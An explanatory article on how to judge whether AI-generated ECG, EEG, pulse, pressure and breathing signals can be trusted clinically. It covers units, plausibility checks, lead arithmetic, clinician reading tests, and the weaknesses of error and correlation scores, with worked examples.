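# Checking whether AI-generated physiological signals can be trusted for clinical use

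## What generated physiological signals are, and what a check must show

A physiological signal is a record of a bodily function over time, such as the voltage on the skin above the heart, the pressure inside an artery or the flow of air through the nose. Sensors take the readings, often hundreds of times a second, and clinicians use the traces to diagnose illness and to monitor patients whose condition may change quickly. A generated signal is a trace, or part of one, that a computer model produced instead of a sensor. Such signals are in demand because electrodes come loose, people take off their smartwatches, some measurements require a tube in an artery, and recordings of rare diseases are scarce.

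A generated trace can look like a good heart recording and still differ from what the patient's heart was doing at that moment. Often the trace has the right shape but the wrong size, which matters because clinicians make many diagnoses by measuring the height of a wave. The right size depends on the signal.

### The signals, their units and what their size means

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity in millivolts (mV). Electrodes on the limbs and chest give 12 views of the heart, known as leads. According to the ECG chapter of StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, printouts use a fixed scale of 10 mm of height per millivolt and 25 mm of width per second. Cardiologists therefore often quote voltages in millimetres, where 1 mm means 0.1 mV.

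Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves, which Cascino and Shea (2026) explain in *Electrocardiography*. The P wave marks the electrical activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex, a sharp spike, marks the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and body. The ST segment, which is normally flat, comes next, followed by the T wave, during which the ventricles recover electrically. *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* gives amplitudes of about 1 mV for the QRS complex, 0.1 to 0.2 mV for the P wave and 0.1 to 0.3 mV for the T wave.

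Some ECG diagnoses depend on timing, and others on voltage, which is read as height on the trace. A QRS complex that lasts 120 milliseconds or more points to a block or delay in the heart's electrical conduction. One criterion for a thickened left ventricle is that the upward R wave in one chest lead and the downward S wave in another add up to more than 35 mm (3.5 mV). An ST segment 1 mm (0.1 mV) above or below the baseline is abnormal, and a rise of that size in neighbouring limb leads is a standard sign of a heart attack. An error of 0.1 mV, a tenth of the height of a typical QRS complex, can therefore change the diagnosis.

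The electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain activity through the scalp. Its voltages are well below the 1 mV of a typical QRS complex, so they are measured in microvolts (µV), or thousandths of a millivolt. Readers of an EEG look at the frequency of the waves, in cycles per second (Hz), as well as their size. Freedman (2025), in *Electroencephalography*, describes the normal waking pattern as alpha waves of 8 to 12 Hz and about 50 µV towards the back of the head, with faster, smaller beta waves at the front. Large, slow delta waves, at 1 to 4 Hz and 50 to 350 µV, are normal in deep sleep, but in a waking patient they suggest a problem such as depressed consciousness or dementia.

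A sensor records the photoplethysmogram (PPG), or pulse wave, by shining light on the skin and measuring how much comes back or passes through. The reading rises and falls with the volume of blood in the arteries, which is how a smartwatch counts heartbeats. The PPG has no widely accepted unit (Charlton, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022, *Wearable Photoplethysmography for Cardiovascular Monitoring*). Its height varies with the place on the body, the spacing of the light and the detector, and the contact with the skin, so the sizes of two people's pulse waves are hard to compare. Clinicians do get one absolute number from the PPG, oxygen saturation, which is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. A fingertip sensor estimates it by switching quickly between red and infrared light. *PPG EduKit* gives 96 to 99% as the usual range in healthy people.

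The arterial pressure wave has a similar outline to the pulse wave, but its values, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), matter most. The peak of each wave is the systolic pressure and the lowest point is the diastolic pressure. According to OpenAnesthesia's *arterial blood pressure monitoring*, a small dip on the way down, the dicrotic notch, occurs at roughly the time the heart's aortic valve closes. A generated pressure wave with a well-shaped notch still gives the wrong blood pressure if the wave sits 20 mmHg too low.

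Breathing signals are read mostly as changes from the same person's earlier breathing. Sensors at the nose and mouth measure airflow, and elastic belts around the chest and abdomen measure breathing effort. The sleep-study chapter of StatPearls (2026) defines an apnoea as a fall in airflow of at least 90% for 10 seconds or longer. A hypopnoea is a fall of at least 30% for the same time, together with a drop in oxygen saturation of at least 3% or a brief arousal on the EEG. Medicare, the US public insurer, requires a 4% drop in saturation.

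An overnight sleep study, or polysomnogram, records most of these signals at once, along with eye movements and muscle activity. It is hard to generate, partly because the channels have such different sampling rates. The study *The ventilatory response to arousal from sleep is elevated in young individuals* sampled the EEG 512 times a second, the breathing belts 64 times and one of the airflow sensors 16 times. At 512 samples a second, a lost minute of EEG is 30,720 missing values. The channels also depend on each other. When airflow stops, the belts still move if the airway is blocked, but not if the effort to breathe has stopped, which is called central apnoea. A model that rebuilds the belt signal badly can therefore turn one diagnosis into the other. Amplitude matters too, because a 30-second window counts as the deepest stage of sleep only if slow waves of more than 75 µV fill over 20%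 of it.

### Four uses of generation

The simplest use is to fill a gap. When a sensor drops out for seconds or hours, the model supplies the missing stretch from what came before and after it and from other signals recorded at the same time. A second use is to rebuild a whole channel, such as that of an EEG electrode that failed or was never attached. Both count as imputation, because the model completes a real recording. Both can also be tested directly. The evaluator hides part of an intact recording from the model and compares the output with the hidden original, which serves as the reference signal. The gaps that need filling in practice have no original, so the test always uses artificial gaps in their place.

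Translation turns one kind of signal into another. A much-studied example is generating an ECG, which carries more information about the heart, from a pulse wave, which a watch can record all day. A reference exists if somebody recorded both signals from the same person at the same time. But the two signals measure different things, so the target may contain details that nobody could infer from the source. A pulse wave gives the timing of heartbeats fairly directly. It is much less clear how much it reveals about a 0.1 mV shift in the ST segment, and a model may fill in a typical one.

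The fourth use is to invent recordings that belong to no patient, usually to train other software or to share data without exposing anyone. Real examples of some conditions are scarce. In PTB-XL, a widely used public collection of 21,799 ECGs, only 73 are labeled with atrial flutter and only 27 with supraventricular tachycardia, both abnormal heart rhythms, and a program can't learn much from 27 examples. An invented recording has no reference signal, so its accuracy can't be measured. We can only check whether it is believable, whether a batch of them resembles a batch of real ones, and whether they help with the task they were made for.

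Generating data to share is also a different task from generating data for rare cases. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, a 2026 viewpoint on heart research by Baschet, Marque and colleagues, distinguishes synthetic data that stand in for a real dataset from synthetic data that simulate cases nobody observed. A stand-in succeeds if analyzing it gives the same answers as analyzing the original would. Meeting that standard doesn't make the data useful for studying rare conditions or new populations, because a faithful copy of a dataset with 27 cases of a condition still contains very little information about that condition.

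### How the models work, and what z-scoring removes

Most of the models belong to a few families. An autoencoder compresses a signal into a short code and learns to rebuild the signal from that code, which lets it restore incomplete or noisy input. When several signals could fit the same input, it tends to produce the typical one and lose the rare one. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One generates signals, the other classifies signals as real or generated, and training pushes the first towards outputs that the second classifies as real. This rewards plausible signals, which may not be accurate for a given patient. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step. To generate a signal, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, often guided by extra information such as a diagnosis or another channel. This is slow because it takes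 many steps.

Whatever the family, developers commonly prepare the data by z-scoring, which means subtracting a signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. For example, a toy heartbeat with five samples of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 mV has a mean of 0.2 mV and a standard deviation of 0.4 mV, so its z-scored values are −0.5, −0.5, 2, −0.5 and −0.5. If a second patient's spike is twice as tall, the samples are 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0 mV. The mean is then 0.4 mV and the standard deviation 0.8 mV, so the z-scored values are the same and the model receives identical input for both patients.

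In a sleep study, oxygen saturation is in the nineties while ECG voltages are around one, so without rescaling, a training procedure that minimises squared error would reduce error almost entirely in the channels with large values. Rescaling seems to remove little of clinical value from the pulse wave, because its height depends so much on the device and how the device fits. But in an ECG or a pressure wave, rescaling removes the amplitudes that clinicians measure.

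To restore the units, the developer multiplies the signal by the standard deviation and adds the mean. For a short gap, the developer can take both numbers from the intact part of the same channel and assume they stayed the same during the gap. If the whole channel is missing, there are no such numbers for that patient. Suppose the developer instead averages the two toy patients' values, which gives a mean of 0.3 mV and a standard deviation of 0.6 mV. Both patients then get a spike of 1.5 mV, which is too tall for one and too short for the other, even though its shape is exactly right for both.

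### Five levels of evidence

The broadest recent survey of how researchers evaluate these models is a review by Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026), in *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*. Their search found 379 records from January 2015 to December 2025, of which 256 met their criteria. They studied 120 of these in depth, chosen to cover the range of signals and methods. They state that this is not a formal systematic review or meta-analysis, so it gives a good overview of current practice but does not measure how well the models work on average.

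Their grouping of uses differs slightly from the four above. "Restoration" covers noise removal and filling in gaps and missing channels, "cross-modal generation" is translation, and invented recordings count as either "augmentation" (extra training data for other software) or "synthesis" (signals meant to be used on their own).

Bao and colleagues found that many studies rely on a single kind of evidence, and they sort the possible kinds into five levels.

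| Level | What the evaluator does | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Signal similarity | Compares each output with its reference signal, using error or correlation scores | Small features that matter clinically |
| Dataset distribution | Compares a batch of generated signals with a batch of real ones | Copies of the training data; rare conditions missing from both batches |
| Physiological validity | Checks structures that carry meaning, such as P waves, intervals or EEG frequency bands | Normal-looking signals that don't match the patient |
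| Task utility | Tests whether the generated signals improve another program's results on real data | Gains from shortcuts or from overlap between training and test patients |
| Generalisation and robustness | Repeats the tests on new patients, devices or hospitals | Settings nobody tried |

An example shows the gap between the first level and the third. Suppose a model copies a one-second heartbeat perfectly, except that it flattens a 0.1 mV ST elevation lasting 100 milliseconds. The root mean squared error over the beat is only about 0.03 mV, which is small compared with a 1 mV spike, but the sign of a heart attack is gone. Dataset comparisons can also mislead. Some use the Fréchet inception distance, a score from image generation that compares features a neural network extracts from each batch. The original network extracts image features, so for an ECG the score is only as good as the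 network that replaces it.

Bao and colleagues hold that the evidence has to fit the claim, so a study need not meet all five levels, and a higher level is not always better. For a claim that invented ECGs help a program recognise a rare rhythm, a fair test on real recordings may be enough, if they come from patients whose data was not used to develop the generator or the program. The team doesn't have to show that each invented ECG would satisfy a cardiologist. A team that claims to restore damaged recordings has to show that the meaningful parts survived, and a lower average error doesn't show this. Claims about reusable synthetic data or clinical use need still more evidence, including tests outside the original dataset.

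Baschet and colleagues are stricter in that they want every cardiology study that uses synthetic data to report at least fidelity to the real data, usefulness for the task, and resistance to attempts to identify people in the training set. This seems right for synthetic patient records that other hospitals will download. It fits less well when a model fills in ten seconds of a patient's own chart, because no data is being shared and the main question is whether those ten seconds are correct. The claim-dependent rule handles both cases.

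A cardiologist who measures an ST segment on a lead rebuilt by a model relies on the output matching the patient's actual voltage at that moment. Better results from a downstream program can't establish that match, because the program may need only the rhythm. Realistic-looking signals can't establish it either. The evidence has to come from comparing the model's output with a reference signal, in millivolts, in patients new to the model.

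## Checking physiological plausibility within and between channels

A trace is plausible if a living body and a working sensor could have produced it. Testing this takes no reference signal, so an evaluator can test any kind of generated signal, including invented recordings. It makes sense to start with the simplest checks, which cover the range of the values and how fast they change, then check the order and timing of the waves, the frequency content, and finally the agreement between channels.

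### Ranges and rates of change

Some limits follow from the definitions of the measurements. Oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%, and diastolic pressure can't be higher than the systolic pressure of the same beat. Most limits are less definite, and healthy values are a poor basis for them. A limit based on healthy QRS complexes, for example, would reject the tall ones that suggest a thickened left ventricle. It is safer to take the limits from real recordings of similar patients on similar equipment, and to send a trace that falls outside them to a human reader instead of deleting it.

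Rates of change matter most at the edges of a filled gap. Suppose an R wave climbs 1 mV in 40 milliseconds. At 500 samples a second, the climb takes 20 steps of 0.05 mV each. A jump of 0.5 mV between two neighbouring samples is then ten times as steep as the R wave. Unless the jump is a pacemaker's electrical spike, the most likely cause is a generated stretch that doesn't join up with the real signal.

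Another way to set limits is to look for outliers in a batch. *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (2025) describes a rule that flags a synthetic ECG when its error or distance score lies more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile (the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores). This rule finds occasional failures, but if a model makes every QRS complex a third too small, no ECG stands out from the rest.

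Bad waveforms can also pass checks based on simple statistics. Di Martino and Delmastro (2025), in *Challenges and Limitations in the Synthetic Generation of mHealth Sensor Data*, tested six models that generate an ECG together with skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is used as a sign of stress. They used 10-second windows from three datasets, with 15, 25 and 30 people. They described each window by eight statistics, including its minimum, maximum and mean, and measured the distance between real and generated windows. In the 15-person dataset, the ECGs from the three best models scored 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible. Yet neural networks trained to tell the real ECGs from the generated ones were right about 78%, 96% and 99% of the time for the same three models.

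### Wave order and intervals

Next, the evaluator can run software that finds the P wave, QRS complex and T wave of each beat, then check that the waves come in that order and that the intervals between them are possible. The PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, measures how long the electrical signal takes to pass from the atria to the ventricles.

Which timings are plausible depends on the heart rhythm. Huynh, Tran and Tran (2026), in *An ECG–PPG Physiological Signal Emulator for Calibration and Validation*, built a device that produces an ECG and a pulse wave for testing monitors. It uses hand-written equations, not a trained model, so the correct timing of every wave is known. They set the PR interval to 160 milliseconds for a normal rhythm and 240 for a mild conduction delay. In a form of heart block called Mobitz I, the interval grows from beat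 to beat until one beat drops out, so their example has six P waves and five QRS complexes. In complete heart block, where the atria and ventricles beat independently, their example has six P waves and three QRS complexes. A check that required one P wave per QRS complex would reject both examples, although both represent disease accurately.

The software that measures ECGs also makes mistakes. Huynh and colleagues played one waveform into a commercial ECG recorder at three amplitudes, 0.5, 1 and 2 mV, and at 17 heart rates. The average reported QRS duration rose from 83 ms at the smallest amplitude to 104 ms at the largest, although the shape had hardly changed. In the Mobitz I rhythm, the recorder measured a 200 ms PR interval as 271 ms on average. Comparing generated ECGs with a textbook limit may therefore test the software rather than the ECGs. A better check is to run the same software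 on real recordings and compare the two sets of results.

If the model generated the trace from a description, the evaluator can also compare the two. *DiffuSETS* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model that generates an ECG from a clinical report and the patient's heart rate, age and sex. The ECG's heart rate differed from the requested rate by about 4 beats a minute on average. When the team left out the heart rate, age and sex, the difference grew to 12, and the rates clustered around 55, 80 and 110, which are typical of the slow, normal and fast rhythms named in the reports. Each of these ECGs is believable but has a typical heart rate instead of the patient's.

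Simulated hearts allow a stricter check on timing. *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* (2026) treats the heart as a network of points through which activation spreads. Each point should become active at the earliest time activation can reach it from a neighbour, and the method computes how far a simulation departs from this rule. An ECG generated by a neural network has no activation times, so an evaluator can check only its waves.

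### The frequency spectrum

A Fourier transform splits a signal into sine waves and gives the power at each frequency. In a real ECG that Huynh and colleagues used, 76% of the energy lay between 0.5 and 40 Hz. The standard for diagnostic recordings still extends to 150 Hz, because the sharp QRS complex contains higher frequencies. A generated ECG with almost nothing above 30 Hz is probably too smooth, and its peaks may be too low. Skin conductance changes slowly, so power above 5 Hz is likely to be noise. In an EEG, the evaluator would look for the alpha rhythm in a patient who is awake and relaxed, and delta waves in deep sleep.

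A sampled signal can't contain frequencies above half its sampling rate. Di Martino and Delmastro resampled two of their datasets to 100 samples a second. Any ECG generated at that rate is limited to frequencies of 50 Hz or below, however good the model is.

Evaluations should report EEG band power in physical units as well as percentages. If a model generates an EEG at half the correct amplitude, each frequency band loses three quarters of its power but keeps the same share of the total. The percentages would look correct even though slow waves of 100 µV had shrunk to 50 µV and no longer counted towards deep sleep.

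The power spectrum also does not show when each wave occurs. A real ECG played backwards has the same power spectrum, even though its T wave comes before the QRS complex and its P wave after it, so the check on wave order is still necessary.

Reducing the spectrum to one number makes the check even less reliable. Di Martino and Delmastro compared the spectral entropy of the real and generated data, which measures how evenly power is spread over the frequencies. A smaller difference is better. For the ECGs in the 15-person dataset, the measure correctly separated two poor GANs, which scored about 497, from the other models, which scored below 1. For skin conductance in the same dataset, the two GANs got the best scores, about 538 against 594 or more for the others, although most of the other measures put them well behind the best model.

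### Agreement between the leads of an ECG

Some channels are tied together by arithmetic. Electrodes on the right arm (RA), left arm (LA) and left leg (LL) produce six of the twelve ECG leads, known as the limb leads. Lead I is the voltage difference LA − RA, lead II is LL − RA, and lead III is LL − LA. The leads aVR, aVL and aVF each compare one electrode with the average of the other two. Leads I and II therefore determine the other four:

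- Lead III is lead II minus lead I.
- Lead aVF is lead II minus half of lead I.
- Lead aVL is lead I minus half of lead II.
- Lead aVR is the average of leads I and II with its sign reversed.

For example, aVR is defined as RA − (LA + LL)/2. Leads I and II add up to LA + LL − 2RA, so aVR equals −(I + II)/2. The relations hold at every instant, in healthy and sick hearts alike, because they come from the subtractions that define the leads, not from physiology.

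Suppose a model generates the six values below for one moment in the ST segment, measured from the baseline in millivolts.

| Lead | Generated value | Value that I and II imply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.04 | | |
| II | 0.16 | | |
| III | 0.03 | 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 | −0.09 |
| aVR | −0.10 | −(0.04 + 0.16)/2 = −0.10 | 0 |
| aVL | −0.04 | 0.04 − 0.16/2 = −0.04 | 0 |
| aVF | 0.14 | 0.16 − 0.04/2 = 0.14 | 0 |

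Lead III breaks the relation by 0.09 mV. Rounding can't explain that, because a recorder that rounds every lead to the nearest 0.005 mV produces a difference of at most 0.0075 mV. The other leads agree with each other, so the error is in lead III. An error in lead I would have thrown off all four differences. The error matters because lead III should show an ST elevation of 0.12 mV, above the 0.1 mV limit, but the generated lead looks normal.

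The emulator passes this test almost perfectly, with differences of around 10⁻¹³ µV, because its equations derive every lead from a single electrical source. Trained models don't guarantee this agreement. The review *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Across Multiple Medical Modalities* (2024) found that most multi-lead methods at the time generated each lead independently. *ODE-Constrained Generative Modeling of Cardiac Dynamics for 12-Lead ECG Synthesis* (2024) penalizes a GAN during training when its leads disagree. The penalty makes violations smaller and rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the evaluator still has to check.

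Published error scores can reveal a violation even without the signals. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, trained a network to rebuild a full ECG from three leads. In one experiment the inputs were leads I, II and V3, so arithmetic would have given the remaining limb leads with practically no error. The network's mean squared errors for the limb leads were 0.0006 or more, which is a typical error of about 0.025 mV if the signals were in millivolts. The network's output therefore violated the relations between the limb leads, unless the real recordings already did.

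Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because incorrect leads can still satisfy the relations. If a model shrinks all six leads in the table to 60% of their correct size, every relation still holds, even though lead II falls from 0.16 to 0.096 mV and no lead reaches the 0.1 mV limit. The relations also hold automatically, however wrong I and II are, if a developer generates only I, II and the six chest leads and calculates the other four. The chest leads have no such exact relations among themselves. Z-scoring each lead separately breaks the relations because it divides each lead by a different number, so the evaluator has to convert the signals back to millivolts before testing.

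### Agreement between different signals

The rules are looser for signals from different sensors. An ECG and a pulse wave from the same person should show the same heart rate, with one pulse for each QRS complex. Illness can cause fewer pulses than heartbeats, because a beat that starts in the ventricles may pump too little blood for the sensor to register. Extra pulses are much harder to explain.

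Each pulse should also follow the R peak, the tip of the QRS spike, by a plausible delay. Huynh and colleagues model this delay as the time the heart takes to start ejecting blood plus the time the pressure wave takes to travel along the arteries. They set it to 209 milliseconds for a normal rhythm and 244 for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles.

Checking the delay between heartbeat and pulse on every beat can catch errors that comparing average rates would miss. Suppose a model generates an ECG at 75 beats a minute and a pulse wave at 76. The heartbeats are 800 milliseconds apart and the pulses about 789, so the delay shrinks by roughly 10.5 milliseconds on every beat. If it starts at 210 milliseconds, it reaches zero after about 20 beats, or 16 seconds, and from then on each pulse arrives before the heartbeat that should have caused it.

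The tolerance has to allow for measurement error. Huynh and colleagues measured a delay of 217 milliseconds at the output of their device for the normal rhythm, 8 more than they had set, and traced most of the excess to a filter in the circuit. In ventricular tachycardia the excess was 30 milliseconds. They attribute the additional 21 or so to the pulse being only 44% of its normal height, which made its starting point harder to locate.

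In a sleep study, oxygen saturation falls some seconds after breathing stops, because blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the finger. A saturation trace that drops at the same time as the airflow, or before it, probably didn't come from the same event. The chest and abdomen normally rise and fall together, but they often move in opposite directions when the patient is trying to breathe against a blocked airway. Their movement should fit the airflow throughout the event. Wrong signals could still pass this check if a model flattened the traces from both the chest and abdominal belts while the airway was blocked, because the channels would then consistently show central apnoea, in which the patient makes no effort to breathe.

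Few studies directly test whether generated signals agree with each other. Di Martino and Delmastro conclude that current models struggle to keep signals consistent with each other, but they scored the ECG and the skin conductance separately. This was reasonable because a pooled score can hide the failure of one signal. For the best model, the diffusion model BioDiffusion, their neural networks picked out the generated ECGs about 78%, 89% and 73% of the time in the three datasets, and the generated skin conductance about 67%, 66% and 53%. For two other models, the training settings that gave the best ECG often gave poor skin conductance.

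This shows that the models learned one signal better than the other, but it doesn't show that the two are mismatched. Shuffling the generated data to pair each ECG with the skin conductance from a different window of the same class would not change the separate scores. A direct test would train a classifier to tell true pairs from shuffled pairs in real data, then apply it to the generated pairs. The closest the study came was to train stress and emotion classifiers on both signals. Their scores on real data were 0.7 to 6.2 percentage points lower when they were trained on BioDiffusion's data instead of data from real people, but this doesn't establish that the generated signals match, because a classifier can do well on the ECG alone.

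In the emulator study, the two signals belong together because one schedule of heartbeats drives both. Huynh and colleagues planned to compare their ECGs with real ones from PhysioNet, a public archive, but their procedure normalises the amplitude before it calculates correlation and error, so it can't show whether the waves have the right height in millivolts. Their results also include no scores for this comparison.

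Their own recorder test shows why the height matters. The 0.5, 1 and 2 mV versions of the waveform differed only in scale, and after normalisation they correlated at 0.996 or better. Yet at 2 mV the recorder printed diagnoses that it had not printed at the smaller sizes: high voltage in the left ventricle at all 17 heart rates, enlargement of the right atrium at 11 of them and ST elevation at 8.

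### Whether clinicians can tell the difference

Many teams finish by asking doctors to sort real recordings from generated ones, often calling this a "Turing test". Guan and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both did this. In *Towards High-Fidelity ECG Generation*, Russo, Rebelo and colleagues gave the task to a cardiologist, a less experienced internist and a final-year medical student. The 2023 study *MedalCare-XL* used ECGs from a physical simulation of the heart rather than a trained model.

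| Study | Readers | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | 3 | 50 in total, real and generated | 52%, 44% and 44% correct |
| Russo and colleagues | 3 | 10 real, 10 generated | Majority took 8 generated ECGs for real and 2 real ones for generated |
| Lai and colleagues | 2 | 50 real, 50 generated | Each reader suspected real and generated ECGs about equally often |
| *MedalCare-XL* | 2 | 200 readings of diseased ECGs, half of them simulated | 83% correct |

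The tests with trained models all gave results close to chance, but they were small. Somebody who guesses on 50 ECGs will score between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time, and a reader with a modest ability to spot fakes would often score in the same range. One of Russo's readers called all 20 recordings real. That counts as ten fakes that passed as real, though the reader may only have seen no reason to suspect anything.

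Readers who accept an ECG as real may still get the wrong diagnosis from it. Russo's readers disagreed about the diagnoses of generated ECGs they had taken for real. The model was trained on z-scored leads, so its training data contained no voltages in millivolts. In the study by Lai and colleagues, experts judged that 24 of 100 generated ECGs did not fully match the reports that had guided them.

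Guan and colleagues asked physicians to look for heart attacks using only rebuilt ECGs. The physicians found all 26 heart attacks but also reported heart attacks in 16 of the 29 cases that had none. The study did not compare these readings with the same physicians' readings of the original ECGs, so it is unclear how many of the false alarms came from the model. Some errors are normal even with real ECGs. In *MedalCare-XL*, clinicians misjudged the disease in 38 of 100 readings of real ECGs and 61 of 100 readings of simulated ones.

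Larger tests would not remove the main weakness, which is that a believable trace may belong to nobody or to the wrong person. A trace that belongs to nobody is fine as an invented recording but is a serious fault in a patient's chart, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't yet produce ECGs tailored to individual patients. Suppose a model fills a ten-second gap in one patient's ECG with ten seconds from another patient of similar age and heart rate. The values are in range, the waves are in order, the spectrum is normal and the limb leads agree exactly. A cardiologist would correctly call the segment a real ECG, even though it came from the wrong patient.

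Of the checks so far, only comparing the signal with a channel that a sensor recorded from the same patient at the same time has a good chance of exposing the swap. If a finger sensor was working during the gap, its pulses would probably not line up with the borrowed heartbeats. But this comparison checks only the timing of the beats, not the height of the ST segment.

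## Scoring waveform similarity: squared error, correlation and dynamic time warping

An evaluator would immediately reject the ten seconds of ECG borrowed from another patient if they could be compared with the patient's own ECG. A test with artificial gaps provides both signals. Thousands of such pairs are too many to inspect by eye, so researchers reduce each comparison to a number, usually squared error, percentage difference, Pearson correlation or dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses time before comparing two signals. Each measure leaves out some of the differences between the signals, so a generated signal may score well only because its errors are among those left out.

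### Four wrong versions of one beat

An example small enough to work by hand makes this visible. The reference is one heartbeat, sampled every 100 milliseconds, in millivolts:

0, 0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0

The 1.0 is the peak of the QRS complex, the two values of 0.2 are a raised ST segment and the 0.4 is the T wave. A real recording has hundreds of samples per beat, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose four models produce these traces:

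| Generated trace | Values (mV) | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken beat | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.08, 0.08, 0.16, 0, 0 | Every wave has 40% of its correct height |
| Late beat | 0, 0, 0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0 | Everything comes 100 ms late |
| Wide beat | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0 | The QRS complex lasts two samples instead of one |
| Flat line | 0.225 throughout | There is no beat, only the reference's average |

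Call the reference samples x₁ to xₙ, the generated samples y₁ to yₙ, and their averages x̄ and ȳ. The standard scores are then:

- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)²
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE
- Percentage root-mean-square difference: PRD = 100 × √[Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² / Σ xᵢ²]
- Pearson correlation: r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

For the shrunken beat, the errors are 0.6 mV at the peak, 0.12 mV at each ST sample and 0.24 mV at the T wave. Their squares add up to 0.446, and dividing by eight samples gives an MSE of 0.056. The RMSE, 0.24 mV, is easier to read because it is in the same units as the signal. For the PRD, the squares of the reference values add up to 1.24, and the square root of 0.446/1.24 is 0.6, or 60%. The correlation is exactly 1. The table gives these scores for all four traces, along with the DTW distance, which needs a longer explanation.

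| Generated trace | MSE (mV²) | RMSE (mV) | PRD | Correlation | DTW (squared differences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken beat | 0.056 | 0.24 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Late beat | 0.230 | 0.48 | 122% | −0.10 | 0 |
| Wide beat | 0.125 | 0.35 | 90% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Flat line | 0.104 | 0.32 | 82% | undefined | 0.84 |

Correlation gives the shrunken beat a perfect score because the formula subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its spread. Multiplying a trace by any positive number, or moving it up or down, leaves the score unchanged. A beat at 1% of its correct height would also score 1. The flat line has no spread to divide by, so its correlation is undefined.

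PRD comes from research on compressing ECGs, where a percentage lets engineers compare distortion in recordings of different amplitudes. The result depends on where the signal's zero is. If we add 1 mV to every sample of both the reference and the shrunken beat, the errors stay the same, but the reference values get larger and the PRD falls from 60% to 19%. Several works on compression, including *A Study on Dictionary Selection in Compressive Sensing for ECG Signals Compression*, also give a normalised version, PRDN, which subtracts the reference's mean in the denominator. *Effective high compression of ECG signals at low level distortion* reports both because of this baseline problem. The PRDN of the shrunken beat is 73% with or without the added millivolt, and a flat line at the reference's mean always scores 100%.

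All these scores treat every sample alike. In the shrunken beat, the peak accounts for 81% of the squared error and the two ST samples for only 6%, although the ST level has dropped from 0.20 to 0.08 mV, below the 0.1 mV limit. *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Evaluation of ECG Signal Quality* similarly notes that in compressed ECGs, a small distortion near the baseline can hide a P wave and so do more harm than a larger one in the QRS complex. It adds that such scores correlate only weakly with the loss of diagnostic information.

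### Why squared error can prefer a flat line

The flat line has a lower MSE (0.104) than the late beat (0.230), although a cardiologist could read the height of the QRS complex and the ST level from the late beat and neither from the flat line. The late beat has the higher MSE because its delay adds to the error twice, once where the peak should be and again where it appears.

A delayed signal can have a higher mean squared error (MSE) than a flat line, and the delay at which this happens depends on the signal's shape. For a pure sine wave of amplitude A that lags by an angle φ, the MSE is A²(1 − cos φ), while a flat line at the mean scores A²/2. The two are equal at a lag of 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle, which is 139 milliseconds at 72 cycles a minute. The QRS complex is a narrow spike, so a much shorter delay moves it completely off the reference spike.

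The same thing happens with real ECGs. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Electrocardiogram Time-Series*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2025) shifted an ECG in time by increasing amounts, and the MSE rose from 0.281 to 1.579 though the waves hadn't changed. They also give an example of a slightly shifted ECG that scored worse than a flat line. They propose a Fréchet distance between batches, using features from a network trained on ECGs, which stayed at 0.022 throughout the shifts. But this score depends only on the averages and spread of each batch's features, so it has a weakness when used to evaluate gap filling, because shuffling the generated ECGs among the patients would not change it.

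Squared error also affects what a model learns, since many models train by minimising it. Suppose a beat is equally likely to come on time or 100 ms late, and the input doesn't show which. A model that picks one of the two beats has an MSE of 0 half the time and 0.230 the other half, an average of 0.115. A model that outputs the average of the two, which is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0, has an MSE of 0.0575 either way. Averaging halves the expected error, but the output peaks at 0.6 mV and matches neither possible beat. In general, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible signals, weighted by their probability. Bao and colleagues list over-smoothing and the loss of abnormalities as the main risks when models restore damaged signals.

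Tang and colleagues trained several networks with a squared-error loss to generate ECGs from other recordings. In their heart-sound example, every network except their own produced a flat line. Their network placed the R waves correctly with the same kind of loss, so squared error doesn't force a flat output when the network can extract the timing from the input.

*PPG2ECG* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that translates pulse waves into ECGs. Every 10-second window was z-scored, so a flat line at the window's mean has an RMSE of exactly 1.00, whatever the recording. On the main test set, the model's RMSE was 1.07, slightly worse than the flat line, and its average correlation with the real ECG was 0.19. Yet its heart rate was wrong by only about 4 beats a minute on average. Matching generated R peaks with real ones, allowing 50 milliseconds either way, gave an F1 score of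 0.74 (1 means no missed and no extra peaks), whereas a flat line would score 0. The model therefore had most of the heartbeats in roughly the right places, which RMSE could not detect.

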